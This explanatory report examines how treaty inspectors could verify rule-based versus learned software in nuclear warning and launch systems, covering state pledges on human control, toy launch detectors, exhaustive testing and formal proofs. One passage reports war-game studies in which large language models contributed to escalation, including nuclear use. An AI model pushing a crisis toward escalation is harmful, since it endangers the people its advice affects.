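# Verifying rule-based and learned software in nuclear warning and launch systems

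## How warning and launch software works, and what states have promised about it

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn a nuclear-armed state of attack and carry its leader's orders to the weapons. Its software detects missile launches in satellite data, calculates where the missiles will land, presents the results to officers and leaders, and encodes and routes any order that follows. For most of these systems' history, programmers wrote the decision logic as explicit rules. In machine learning, a training procedure instead fits a large set of numbers to example data, and those numbers determine the software's output. Such learned software could distinguish a missile's exhaust from a forest fire or summarise a crisis for a president.

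If states agreed to limit learned components in this chain, each would want to know whether the others were complying. This software is among the most secret that any state owns, and no treaty has ever let foreign inspectors examine it. Any estimate of what inspectors could confirm has to draw on computer science, safety engineering, warhead verification and older agreements on missile readiness.

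States define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. In China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The American definition covers the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision making, and directing and managing forces. A treaty that used the term without listing the systems it covers would therefore mean different things to the two countries.

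### From sensor to launch order

The American chain is the best documented. As far as outsiders can tell, the others follow the same broad order.

Early-warning satellites detect ballistic missiles by the heat of their engines, which burn for a few minutes and give off a great deal of infrared light. The satellites' sensors register this light as a bright point against a background of sunlit cloud, fires and gas flares, and send a stream of brightness readings to the ground. Detection software subtracts the background it expects, keeps the points that exceed a threshold, and tests from one frame to the next whether a point persists and moves as a rocket would. If it does, the software compares its brightness and path with stored profiles of known missiles and estimates the type, launch site and heading. Engineers have to set the threshold high enough to limit false alarms but low enough to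 avoid missing a real launch. A learned component would fit naturally here, since a classifier trained on recordings of past launches could replace thresholds set by hand.

Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon. Radar software joins successive echoes into a track. After the engines stop, the missile's path depends mostly on gravity, so the software can fit a ballistic curve to the track and extend it to predict an impact area.

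In attack assessment, software merges satellite and radar tracks so that it doesn't count the same missile twice, totals the missiles, and lists likely targets and arrival times. Officers at a warning centre then judge whether the attack is real. They look for agreement between sensors that work on different physical principles, because a reflection that sets off an infrared detector should not appear on radar. In November 1979, displays at American command centres showed a large Soviet attack after test scenario data entered the live system. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations and found no launches.

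If the officers think the warning is credible, they bring in the leader. In the United States this is the president, who has sole authority to order nuclear use. Decision-support software displays the incoming tracks, the time to impact, and response options that planners prepared in advance. Staff turn the leader's choice into a short coded message, and communications software sends it over several separate channels in case some fail. Launch crews check the codes and act jointly to fire. At this stage the software mostly checks for exact matches, confirming that the code is right and that the second crew member has also acted. Training it on data would add little, and engineers have good reason to want simple fixed logic.

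Analysts divide the same system by function. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, concentrate on strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting, which covers guiding weapons and choosing their targets. Su and colleagues note that most discussion of artificial intelligence in NC3 concerns these three areas. The transmission of the launch order gets much less attention.

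### Launch on warning and the minutes it leaves

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads explode. States usually adopt it because they fear losing missiles in fixed silos. The US Departments of Defense and State tend to prefer the term "launch under attack" for a launch that follows warning from several independent sensors. Su and colleagues consider that term misleading because the American missiles would still launch before any attacking warhead exploded.

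An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites detect the launch within a minute or so, but radar confirms it only some minutes later, and officers need more time to assess the warning and reach the president. If the president orders a launch, crews need several minutes to receive the order, check it and get their missiles out of the silos. By common public estimates, this leaves the president ten minutes or less to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in ten to fifteen minutes, leaving almost no time for a decision. These figures are rough, and the official timelines are secret.

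Nuclear-armed neighbours have even less time to assess an attack. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting with India in May 2025, his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

The United States keeps the option of launching on warning, and outside analysts commonly say Russia does too. China has an official policy of no first use, which does not rule out launching on warning. In written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), an American witness described a Chinese policy shift towards a "launch-on-warning or early-warning counterstrike posture". Su and colleagues cite Yang Chengjun, a retired colonel of China's rocket force, who put the country's reaction time at a few minutes and said it could retaliate before enemy weapons landed. An American assessment and one retired officer's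 remark are weak evidence of how Chinese forces would behave in a crisis.

Launch on warning increases reliance on software because it rules out the simplest test for a false alarm, which is waiting to see whether warheads detonate. All the evidence of an attack available when the decision is made has come through sensors and programs. In September 1983, the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko satellite system falsely indicated an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as false.

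### What is known about learned components in service

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) dates the use of automation and artificial intelligence in nuclear operations back decades. That is fair if "AI" includes any program that automates a judgement, such as Oko, but it does not show that anyone has put a learned component into a warning system.

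The strongest public evidence that US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, now uses learned software is a March 2026 statement by its head. He said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams" (quoted by Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). So the command uses learned software somewhere, but he named no warning system. He tied the remark to a departmental drive for an "AI-first" workforce, which suggests tools for analysts and staff at least as much as software in the systems that carry warnings from satellites to the president.

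Su and colleagues, writing in October 2025, reviewed efforts to build the early warning systems that a launch-on-warning posture needs and found that AI had "not yet been directly associated" with them. They add that many nuclear-armed states have explored the possibility. Such research may or may not lead to a deployed system.

China is building a layered network of early-warning satellites, over-the-horizon radars and radars for detecting stealthy aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. Much of this description comes from the US Defense Department. Analysts think that joint theatre command posts collect and process the data, but this is an inference from outside and doesn't establish what kind of software they use. Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, is among the Chinese specialists who write about the risks. He has warned that opaque AI in nuclear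 control systems would make people doubt its outputs in an emergency, though this doesn't show that China has installed such AI.

There is even less evidence about Russia. Western studies cited by Su and colleagues find broad agreement among Russian experts that people should stay at the centre of decisions on nuclear use, which seems to fit Russian military thinking for the near term. This evidence concerns attitudes, and it neither identifies nor rules out a learned component in a Russian warning or command system.

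Other research puts large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into simulated crises. Several of these studies and war games found that the models could contribute to escalation, including nuclear use. The findings are relevant to whether such models should advise leaders, but they are not evidence that any state uses them that way. Su and colleagues also report a common worry that there have been too few nuclear crises to train models on. The shortage probably affects decision support more than detection, because detection software can learn from real exhaust plumes recorded over decades of missile tests and space launches, although there is no recording of a mass attack.

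As of late 2026, the United States is publicly known to use machine learning around its nuclear command, but nobody outside the governments concerned has shown that a learned component is part of the warning-to-launch chain in the United States, Russia or China. Given the secrecy around these systems, the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no such component exists, and a treaty partner would probably want stronger evidence.

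### Three meanings of "verified"

Arms controllers and engineers mean different things by "verification". Treaty verification means gathering and judging information on whether a state keeps its obligations. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or model satisfies a specification, which is an exact statement of what it must and must not do. Engineers also use the term "validation" for checking that the specification itself suits the real world.

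Suppose a detector has this specification: raise an alarm whenever a source above a certain brightness appears over a missile field and persists for ten seconds. Engineers prove that the code does exactly this for every possible input, so it passes formal verification. Then one evening the sun, the satellite and a bank of high cloud line up, a reflection glows for fifteen seconds, and the alarm sounds. The code is correct and the specification is bad. The detector fails validation. (The usual explanation of the 1983 false alarm is close to this, with sunlight on high clouds as the cause, though nobody had formally proved Oko's software correct.)

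If a treaty banned learned components from early warning, a rule-based detector would comply, and inspectors would only need to confirm that it contained no such components. A learned detector that handled cloud reflections much better would breach the treaty. Whether a system is lawful, whether its code is correct and whether it is safe to rely on are separate questions.

### What states have promised

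Existing commitments concern human control, and none bans learned components from NC3. Differences in their wording considerably affect what an inspector might look for.

The United States has made the broadest national statement. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration said the country would "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". That same year, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France and the United Kingdom promise "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", wording that the UN General Assembly later quoted.

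The word "informing" extends the promise from the launch decision to the warning system, since satellite detections and attack assessments inform the leader. But the governments have not published a list of the actions they regard as critical, so an officer who watches a screen while software classifies plumes might or might not count as a human in the loop. Su and colleagues observe that states broadly agree that people must keep control but have yet to define which specific actions this covers. It is also unclear whether a person who approves a machine's finding has really decided anything.

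Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House wording reproduced in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary repeated the point. The statement covers only the decision itself, so a state could honour it while using learned components to detect the launch, assess the attack and draft the recommendation, as long as a person made the decision. Also in 2024, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed the Blueprint for Action from a summit on responsible military AI, which includes a point on human control in nuclear decisions. Russia is party to none of these statements.

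The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December 2025. The resolution "demands" that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, until the weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also invites them to tell relevant forums, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", how they put those policies into effect, and calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures. Like other Assembly resolutions of this kind, it is not legally binding.

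The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of those have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the text or abstained, so China, which is not among the nine, must have abstained. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against the text even though it was very close to their own declared policy. The American delegation said a companion resolution on military AI risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.,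 Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That suggests an objection to UN governance of AI in general more than to human control of nuclear weapons.

For a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, a firmer commitment looked possible. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese, Russian and American officials were discussing the role of AI in nuclear command before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, and might reach an understanding on it. *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах*, a Russian-language summary by the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo.az, relays the story, which relies on unnamed sources.

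The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a joint declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Only the last of its four short points concerns nuclear weapons. In it, the leaders repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but they set no date for it. The declaration doesn't mention AI or command systems. Vladimir Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

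A day later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a separate understanding between Donald Trump and Xi. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are different promises, and neither mentions nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays Xinhua's account that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together so that AI "remains under human control", which is vaguer still. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for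 AI.) The Lima sentence of 2024 remains the more exact of the two US–Chinese commitments.

None of these commitments provides for inspection. The General Assembly's request for voluntary information comes closest, but the governments that would have to supply the information voted against the text or abstained. The United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but such a channel lets governments talk after something has gone wrong without letting them examine each other's software. The Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have readily disavowed algorithms that launch weapons by themselves but have made no formal commitment to renounce them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, gave inspection rights covering missiles,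 launchers, bombers and warhead counts, but it expired in February 2026 without a successor.

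## What separates a rule-based component from a learned one

People write the decision logic of a rule-based component, while a learned component's logic lies in its parameters, which are numbers fitted to data during training. But Herbert Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that machine learning is just another way of programming a computer, and that computers have worked on much the same principles since the Second World War.

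Specialists on nuclear weapons draw roughly the same distinction between rule-based and learned software. Vladislav Chernavskikh (2024), in *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), writes that rule-based AI follows rules that developers set, whereas machine learning systems extract statistical patterns from data. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, define rules-based AI by its "human-crafted 'if-then' structured reasoning" and give aircraft autopilots and the control systems of nuclear power plants as examples. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, focus more on what developers can check. They note that developers can lay out and scrutinise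 a set of rules, whereas with machine learning they can scrutinise the training algorithm but, in many current approaches, can't examine the resulting behaviour to the same degree.

SIPRI and the Nuclear Threat Initiative both count rule-based software as a kind of AI, and SIPRI adds that missile early-warning systems already rely on it to identify launches and trajectories. Under that definition, a treaty banning "AI" from early warning would ban the systems now in service. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan warn in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that without an agreed vocabulary, the boundaries of any rule will vary from state to state. They suggest setting red lines for both the type and the extent of AI in nuclear systems. A treaty that did so would need to define each type.

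Anand, Arias and colleagues (2021), in *Preemptive Discussions*, write that early-warning systems have used both AI and machine learning "to various extents, for decades", whereas SIPRI describes them as rule-based. The two sources may disagree about the facts, but they could equally be using different definitions of machine learning. Fitting a detection threshold to old recordings, for example, counts as machine learning only under a broad definition.

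### Four properties that people run together

Rule-based software is, by definition, written by people. Both rule-based and learned software can have or lack each of three other properties that people often assume rule-based software has: a person can read it and see why it produces a given output, it is deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), and it stays fixed once in service.

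| Component | People wrote the logic | Readable | Deterministic | Fixed in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-line alarm rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until the next update |
| Million-line warning program | Yes | In part | Usually | Until the next update |
| Small decision tree fitted to data, frozen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large neural network, frozen | No | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network that keeps training in service | No | Barely | Only between adjustments | No |
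| Frozen chatbot that picks among likely words at random | No | Barely | No | Yes |

Determinism causes the most confusion. A frozen model, whose parameters no longer change once it is in service, does the same arithmetic on the same input every time, so it will always return the same answer to the same satellite reading, whether that answer is right or wrong. Hruby and Miller call the results of machine learning "fundamentally probabilistic". That is right about where the results come from, since training finds statistical patterns and the finished model will be correct only some of the time, but it doesn't mean that a frozen model's answers vary at random.

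Engineers have to take some care to make a learned component give the same output every time it receives the same input. Chips that add many numbers in parallel can round them slightly differently from run to run, so a reading exactly on the decision boundary might be classified either way. Whole-number arithmetic avoids this problem. Chatbots give varying answers mainly because their designers add a random choice among likely words, a feature they can switch off. Rule-based programs can be non-deterministic too. If two radar messages arrive almost together and the result depends on which one the processor handles first, the same attack could produce different displays on different days.

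Whether software stays unchanged depends on how its owner runs it. SIPRI notes that some models keep adjusting their parameters after deployment. Anand and colleagues list this kind of self-improvement among the advantages of deep learning for early warning. A state that froze its model would lose that advantage, at least until it trained and installed a new version. Rule-based software changes too, because SIPRI says rules need "continuous and extensive updates" to cope with new situations. People write each update, but inspectors who read last year's version would not have seen the changes made since.

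### A launch detector as a rule

A toy launch detector shows what an inspector would find in each kind of component. It is far simpler than anything in service, though it follows the American and Russian practice of checking an infrared detection from space against ground radar. It has three inputs:

- Intensity is the brightness of the infrared source, as a ten-bit number from 0 to 1,023.
- Duration is how long the source has lasted, also a ten-bit number, counted in quarter-seconds. The maximum is a little over four minutes.
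- Radar is a single bit, 1 if a radar has confirmed the track and 0 if not.

That makes 21 bits in all, and so 2²¹, or 2,097,152, possible inputs. The output is alarm or no alarm. Written as a rule, the detector looks like this:

```
IF   intensity > 600
AND  duration  > 200
AND  radar     = 1
THEN alarm, OTHERWISE no alarm
```

An inspector who opened this file could understand it in under a minute. It raises an alarm only if the source is fairly bright, the source lasts more than fifty seconds, and radar confirms it. The third line prevents any alarm without radar confirmation, whatever the other two values are, and a short formal proof could verify this. An engineer could explain why the threshold is 600 and not 500 in terms of cloud reflections and gas flares. The explanation might be poor, but the inspector would know what the number does.

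### The same detector as a neural network

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the products and one more parameter, and passes a number to the next layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Anand and colleagues define deep learning as using at least one hidden layer, so the network below barely meets their definition, though most engineers would reserve the term for much larger networks.

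Suppose a state has recordings of past launches and of harmless heat sources, each with a label saying which it was. A training procedure starts with random parameters, compares the network's outputs with the labels, nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the errors, and repeats this many thousands of times. The state then freezes the result. The parameters here are invented for illustration, with x₁ standing for intensity divided by 1,000, x₂ for duration divided by 1,000 and x₃ for the radar bit:

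```
h₁ = max(0,  1.4 − 2.1x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃)
h₂ = max(0,  0.5 − 0.2x₁ − 1.7x₂ + 0.1x₃)
h₃ = max(0,  1.3 − 0.9x₁ − 0.4x₂ − 1.2x₃)

score = 0.1 − 1.6h₁ − 1.9h₂ − 2.3h₃
alarm if score > 0
```

When radar confirms a source with intensity 800 and duration 500, all three hidden units output zero, the score is 0.1, and the alarm sounds. Without radar confirmation, h₃ rises to 0.38, the score falls to about −0.77, and the alarm does not sound. The rule gives the same answer as the network in both cases, and the two detectors agree on roughly 98 per cent of all possible inputs.

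A source with intensity 1,000, duration 1,000 and no radar confirmation might be a refinery fire, very bright and still burning after four minutes. The rule gives no alarm. In the network, h₃ is 1.3 − 0.9 − 0.4 = 0, so the score is 0.1 and the alarm sounds. The same happens for about 7,600 inputs, all very bright, long-lasting sources without radar confirmation. Training could easily produce this behavior. If the brightest and longest sources in the recordings were all real launches, and radar had missed a few of them, ignoring radar for such sources would have reduced the errors.

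An inspector who opened the network's file would find sixteen numbers and a short program that multiplies, adds and compares. People wrote the program, and an inspector could check it thoroughly, but it contains no launch logic. With more numbers and different values, the same program could sort photographs. Everything specific to warning is in the sixteen numbers, which have no labels. The network's behaviour in the refinery fire depends heavily on the 1.3 in the third line. If it were 1.4, the network would never raise an alarm without radar. Nothing in the file marks 1.3 as more important than the numbers around it, and no engineer chose it, so the inspector could not ask one why it has that value. Hruby and Miller write that one can determine a neural network's parameters, but it may be impossible to establish why training arrived at them.

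This particular network is small enough to read. Someone could set x₃ to zero, work out by hand in an hour when h₃ vanishes, and find the inputs for which radar has no effect. Larger networks are harder. A classifier that works on satellite images may have millions of parameters spread over dozens of layers, and Lin writes that a person examining the numbers in an advanced system can't in general turn them into rules that make sense. A frozen network of that size is as deterministic and fixed as the rule but much harder to read. A tester can still run it without understanding it.

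### Are rules predictable and transparent?

SIPRI calls the operations of rule-based AI in nuclear command "predictable and transparent". If this were true of all rule-based software, a treaty that required such software would also ensure that inspectors could understand it. Hruby and Miller cite a forecast by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green that AI for nuclear systems will probably be rules-based because the consequences of failure are so severe. This forecast also suggests that governments expect rule-based software to behave predictably.

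People who call a system "predictable" usually mean that they can say beforehand how it will behave in the situations it will meet. Rules have a limited advantage in this sense. In the weaker sense, that anyone with the program and an input can work out the output, a frozen network is predictable too, as the refinery fire showed. The four-line rule specifies the output for every possible input, but not which events in the world will produce those inputs. Nobody running the Soviet Oko satellites in 1983 expected a false attack warning. Su and colleagues use that incident to illustrate the danger of immature or insufficiently tested warning systems, which can include rule-based ones.

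The toy rule has a gap of this sort. Its radar bit is 0 both when the radar is on and detects nothing and when it is switched off for repairs. The detector would therefore miss a real attack during maintenance, and a reader would see nothing wrong in the four lines. Hruby and Miller call this brittle failure. A rule-based system fails when it meets a condition nobody wrote a rule for, and a learned one fails when it meets a situation unlike its training data. They think that machine learning, given enough data, typically covers many more conditions than rules do. The learned detector could therefore be more dependable in this respect, although Hruby and Miller also stress how little real data there is for some kinds of nuclear warning.

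Some failures would affect both the rule-based and learned versions. Lin argues that an AI that integrated all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the exercise data of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the same data that sensors would report in one. This is a good argument against relying on AI to confirm an attack, but the four-line rule would also have raised the alarm, because its three inputs don't include the direct checks with sensor stations that exposed the error.

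Avin and Amadae observe that computer systems rely on many lines of code, which give developers many chances to make a mistake or overlook an implication, and that a patient adversary can often find and exploit the results. If rules were transparent in practice, their own developers would catch most of these errors. Lin is more careful than SIPRI, writing that a person can trace how a conventional program arrives at its result "at least in principle". How much that helps depends on the amount of code. Hruby and Miller put the American NC3 system at more than 200 systems, and someone who understood each one separately could still miss a fault in how they interact.

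SIPRI's description therefore seems right for small rule-based components but too generous for large ones. SIPRI says that states use rule-based AI for narrow tasks, so some of the predictability it describes may come from the narrowness of the tasks. Avin and Amadae's more modest claim, that developers can scrutinise rules more closely than learned behaviour, holds up better. But developers have the source code, the design documents and colleagues to ask, and a foreign inspector might have none of these.

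### Hard cases for a treaty definition

Defining a component by its origin creates a problem for inspectors, because a file doesn't record where its contents came from. Several ordinary engineering practices make this worse.

An engineer could set the rule's threshold of 600 by running a program that tries every value from 0 to 1,023 on old recordings and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The detector's behaviour would then depend on a number that a procedure fitted to data, so on a literal reading it would be a learned component, even though it would be bit-for-bit identical to a version in which an engineer picked 600 after looking at a chart. Engineers calibrate nearly every sensor against data, so the literal reading would probably make every warning system a learned one. A workable treaty would need to exempt a small number of fitted constants, each declared to inspectors with its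 unit and purpose.

A radar tracking filter could also count as either rule-based or learned, depending on how its constants were set. The filter uses the laws of motion to predict where a missile will be at the next radar pulse, compares the prediction with the new echo, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the echo. How far it moves depends on constants that describe how noisy the radar is and how much the missile might manoeuvre. People wrote the equations, so the filter is rule-based if engineers set the constants from measurements of the radar. If an optimisation program tuned them on recorded tracks, they are fitted parameters, and the filter would need the same exemption as the threshold. The drafters would also have to separate parameters from working memory. A filter is meant to revise its estimate of the missile's position with every echo, so a clause forbidding software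 to change in service could ban it by accident. Some filters also re-estimate their own noise constants as they run, so those constants are not frozen.

Decision trees are harder to place. A training procedure builds one by searching the data for the questions that best separate launches from other events, and the result can be printed as plain if-then rules:

```
IF intensity > 587 AND duration > 214 AND radar = 1 THEN alarm
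IF intensity > 961 AND duration > 880               THEN alarm
OTHERWISE no alarm
```

This is a learned component by origin, since no person decided that a very bright, long-lasting source should override the radar. It is also readable, and an inspector would spot the second line at once. A moratorium on neural networks, which is one proposal for NC3, would not cover it. The drafters would have to decide what worries them. If they are worried about software that nobody can understand, they could permit trees up to a certain size, because a tree with 50,000 branches is no easier to follow than a network. If they are worried that data, not people, set the conditions for an alarm, they would have to ban even the three-line tree. Inspectors would then need the development records, because the printed rules look like something an engineer might have written.

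A state could also replace the neural network with a lookup table. With only 2,097,152 possible inputs, an engineer can run the network on each one, store the answers as ones and zeros in a table of about 262 kilobytes, and delete the network. The detector then looks up each answer instead of computing it from parameters. It behaves exactly as the network did, including on refinery fires, so it should still count as learned. A treaty would have to classify any component derived from a trained model as learned, even after conversion. In the toy case, the pattern of alarms in the table might reveal its origin, because the four-line rule would produce a clean rectangle while the network produces slanted edges and an odd patch in one corner. This conversion works only for small components. A sensor image of a thousand pixels at ten bits each has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, too many for any table.

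A system will often contain both learned and rule-based components. Suppose three learned classifiers each classify a heat source as a missile or not, and a fixed rule sounds the alarm if at least two of them detect a missile and radar confirms it. The detector as a whole has to count as containing learned components, since its output depends on the classifiers' parameters. The classifiers cannot cause an alarm without radar confirmation, but they can suppress one, because no alarm sounds if two of them miss a real missile. A treaty would have to state whether its limits apply to single components or to everything that feeds a decision. One way is to define the limits by function. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, compares the three states' AI-enabled systems by function and argues that functions are a more comparable basis for confidence-building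 measures than the states' shifting official positions. A treaty could similarly name a function, such as classifying a heat source as a launch, and require all software that contributes to it to be rule-based.

Code written by an AI system falls outside both definitions. If an engineer asks a language model for a launch detector and it produces the four-line rule, no person wrote the logic. But the detector doesn't depend on fitted parameters either, because those are in the language model, which isn't part of the warning system. It seems sensible to classify such code as rule-based, because it consists of explicit instructions that people can examine. A treaty would have to say so, and could require named engineers to review the code and take responsibility for it. It would also have to cover what the code contains, because a language model can write a long block of unexplained numbers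 into a program as easily as an if-then rule, and those numbers might come from a trained network.

These cases suggest defining a component as learned if any number or branch that affects its output came from an automated procedure run on data, even if the result was later converted into another form. A short list of declared constants with stated meanings would be exempt. Parameter counts alone would not be enough to define a learned component, because the lookup table has no parameters in the usual sense, and Su, Chernavskikh and Wan note that for advanced AI the relation between a model's technical parameters and its actual capabilities is becoming more complex. A state could still evade this definition in a small component by training a decision tree, having an engineer retype its three lines, and declaring them the engineer's own work. Inspectors could work out exactly what those lines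 do without finding any evidence of where they came from.

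## What inspectors could establish about fixed logic

A treaty that required rule-based components would probably also set conditions on what they do, for example that a launch detector never raises an alarm without radar confirmation. Suppose the host state gives inspectors the detector's code, and assume for now that this is the code that actually runs. The inspectors' ability to confirm that the detector meets the condition depends mostly on how many different inputs it can receive and how much data it retains.

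### Trying every case

Inspectors could test the four-line rule on every possible input. Its 21 input bits allow 2,097,152 cases, which a laptop could test in about a second. The rule needs an intensity above 600 (423 possible values), a duration above 200 (823 values) and a radar bit of 1, so the test should produce 423 × 823 = 348,129 alarms, all with radar confirmation. A single alarm with a radar bit of 0 would show that the program breaks the radar condition, and if none appeared, inspectors could be certain that the condition holds because they had tested every case. The test doesn't depend on how the program works internally, so it would work equally well on the sixteen-parameter network with the same inputs.

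The test assumes that the same input always gives the same output. A detector that read a clock, or counted how often it had run, could pass all two million cases on the day of the inspection and behave differently in a crisis. To rule that out, someone has to read the code and confirm that it has no memory and no other inputs, which takes a minute for four lines.

Real detectors need memory because they compare each frame with earlier ones. If the output depends on the current reading and the previous one, the input has 42 bits, or about 4.4 trillion cases, which a machine running a billion tests a second would finish in about an hour and a quarter. Three readings would take nearly 300 years, and with ten, the number of cases has 64 digits. Testing every case is far less feasible for raw images, since one small frame has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Testers can still sample, but a billion tests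 would cover almost none of the possibilities.

### Proving what nobody can test

Formal verification covers all the cases with one argument. A slightly more realistic detector shows how. It measures the duration itself, by counting bright readings:

```
every quarter-second:
    IF intensity > 600 THEN count = count + 1
    OTHERWISE               count = 0

    IF count > 200 AND radar = 1 THEN alarm
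    OTHERWISE                         no alarm
```

The engineers first write the specification in a formal language. Here it could have two clauses. Under the first, the alarm sounds only if radar has confirmed the track and the last 201 readings have all been above 600. Under the second, the alarm always sounds when both conditions are met. They then translate the program into mathematics, so that each instruction becomes a statement about how the stored values change.

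The difficult step is finding an invariant, a statement that is true when the program starts and stays true every time the program runs through its instructions. To prove that the detector never raises an alarm too early, we can use the invariant that the count is never greater than the number of bright readings in the current unbroken run. Both numbers are zero at the start. If the next reading is bright, the run grows by one and the count grows by at most one. If it isn't, both fall to zero. The invariant therefore holds for any sequence of readings, however long. An alarm requires a radar bit of 1 and a count above 200. By the invariant, such a count means at least 201 bright readings in a row, so the alarm can't come too early.

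The converse is false if the computer stores the count in ten bits. Ten bits can't hold a number above 1,023, so after 1,024 bright readings, a little over four minutes, the count goes back to zero. The alarm then stops for about fifty seconds while the source is still burning. An engineer trying to prove the converse would get stuck here, because the count no longer matches the run of bright readings. Someone reading the code could easily miss the fault, and a tester would find it only by running one test for more than four minutes. Adding one line that stops the count at 1,023 fixes it.

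For larger programs, engineers use a proof assistant, which is software that checks whether a proof of a given theorem is correct (*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems*, 2026). Foreign inspectors could run a checker of their own choosing on the proof, so they wouldn't have to trust the people who wrote it. They would still have to read the specification and decide whether it is the right one. No proof of these two clauses would reveal the four-line rule's blind spot during radar repairs.

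### What Rice's theorem rules out

No scanner can correctly report, for every possible program, whether it meets the radar condition. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

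The reason is that such a scanner could determine whether any given program ever finishes, a problem that Alan Turing had already shown to be unsolvable in general. For any program P, one could build a detector that runs P and, if P finishes, raises an alarm without radar confirmation. This detector breaks the radar condition exactly when P finishes, so a scanner that always judged the condition correctly would also reveal whether P finishes.

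The theorem still allows inspectors to prove the radar condition for a particular program, as with the counting detector above, or to use a scanner that sometimes returns "don't know". Strictly, it applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. One could in principle check a real computer by following it through all its states, but there are usually far too many. Under a treaty, inspectors therefore can't demand a tool that judges whatever code the host has written, but they could require the host to write code simple enough to prove and to supply the proof, and they could treat any program without one as non-compliant.

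Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, so it does not apply to whether a component counts as learned, which depends on where the component's parameters came from.

### The cost of a proof

seL4, an operating-system kernel, is the best-known test of how far formal verification can go. A kernel is the innermost program on a computer and controls what memory and equipment other programs may use. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) still ranks seL4 as the most significant achievement in practical formal verification, although the first full proof dates from 2009. Because seL4 is general-purpose software, the effort of verifying it is only a rough guide to what a warning system would need.

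The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, a common programming language, and some 600 lines of assembly code, which addresses the processor directly. Its developers wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should respond to every request from another program. They then used a proof assistant called Isabelle to prove that the C code never departs from the specification. This proof also rules out entire classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. On some types of processor, it extends to the machine code that the chip executes. The developers also proved integrity and confidentiality, meaning roughly that a program can neither change nor read data without permission.

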